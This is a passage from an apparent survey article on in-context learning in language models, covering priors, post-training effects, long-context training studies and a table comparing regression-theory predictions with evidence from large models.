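Researchers also know the best possible prediction in toy experiments, but nobody knows what prior a language model has learned from text. Its preference for heads is wrong for real coins but could be accurate for coins in stories. This makes the Bayesian account hard to refute, because some unusual prior might explain almost any behaviour.

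Post-training is another difference between models, and its effects vary. Instruction training made Gemma and Llama discount older coin flips more, but made Mistral discount them less. Falck and colleagues suspect that this training also explains why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed their coin test more often than the largest GPT-3 model. In *MatheMagic*, which changes the rules of arithmetic, the ordinary instruction-trained Qwen2.5 7B scored 19.0% without examples and 34.7% with 64. The version specialised in mathematics scored 19.6% without examples, 25.3% with eight and 20.4% with 64. Its extra training on the usual rules may have made the new ones harder to learn.

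Theoretical and experimental results differ on long prompts. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of regression, that a longer prompt at test time can only lower the expected error. In *MatheMagic*, Llama 3 8B improved to 32.7% but got sharply worse after 128 examples. The proof applies to a model that always averages over the whole prompt correctly, which a real language model may not do.

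### How long-context training shifts a model towards the prompt

Whether a model relies on stored knowledge or on the prompt depends partly on how much useful context it had during training. If the context usually contains the answer, the model can reduce its error by finding it there and has less need to store it in its weights. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) tested this in three settings.

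They first trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million weights, on 10 billion tokens of long books. At each size, they changed only the length of the context window. Accuracy on language understanding and on multiple-choice questions without supporting text peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens, and the models predicted ordinary text best at about 8,192. Beyond these lengths, results got worse at all four sizes.

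Part of the decline may come from a mismatch between long training windows and short test questions, since Uzunoglu and colleagues found some evidence that the best window depends on the length of the test. Their second experiment avoids this mismatch by keeping the length fixed. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights to answer questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each training prompt contained eight documents, and none, four or all eight came from the same field as the question.

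Training with more relevant documents made the models more accurate when the test prompt contained helpful documents, but less accurate when it contained misleading documents or none, because the models had learned to depend on the prompt.

In the third experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small models on artificial tasks such as swapping zeros and ones, then gave them demonstrations of a consistent but wrong rule. On tasks with bits and strings, models trained with more demonstrations per prompt followed the wrong rule more. On arithmetic with remainders, the number of demonstrations made no difference. They argue that models come to rely on the context only when doing so is the simpler solution.

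They count following the wrong rule as a weakness, but Wen and colleagues count the same behaviour as success when labels are reversed. Neither following the examples nor resisting them is better in general, since a model should follow a customer's examples but resist many-shot jailbreaking.

Training with useful context also shifted learning toward attention and away from the feed-forward layers, which researchers often associate with stored facts. These results come from small models or short rounds of fine-tuning, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown. But the long-context versions of two released models, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, also did worse than their short-context versions on a range of tests. The balance between recall and learning from the prompt therefore seems to depend partly on training choices, so it can differ between models with the same architecture.

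### Predictions from regression compared with large models

| Prediction from the regression work | Evidence from pretrained language models | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Error keeps falling as examples are added | GPT-4 kept improving up to 500 examples in Vacareanu and colleagues' regression test, but accuracy in text classification usually levels off | Partly |
| A longer prompt never raises the expected error | Llama 3 8B got sharply worse after 128 examples in *MatheMagic* | Fails |
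| The model combines examples instead of copying the nearest | Claude 3 Opus beat nearest neighbours on numbers, but similar examples provide most of the benefit in text classification | Depends on the task |
| The order of the examples does not matter | Order mattered a great deal with eight examples in Shen and colleagues' test, but Bertsch and colleagues found that it mattered less with 1,000 | Fails in short prompts, closer in long ones |
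| Demonstrations act like steps of gradient descent | Fine-tuning on the same examples gave different predictions, and Deutch and colleagues found little similarity inside the model | Fails for fine-tuning of the model itself; open for a smaller internal problem |
| Predictions match those of an ideal Bayesian learner | Samanta and colleagues found updates in the right direction but often of the wrong size | Roughly |
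| The model can learn rules that were not in its training data | Fang and colleagues found small gains from consistent ciphers, and language models struggled with random neural networks | To a limited extent |
| Accuracy falls on unfamiliar kinds of input | de Wynter found this on formal languages | Holds |
| More varied training tasks produce a more general learner | Dong and colleagues' training on artificial tables enabled a language model to learn from up to 1,024 examples | Holds for tables; little tested elsewhere |
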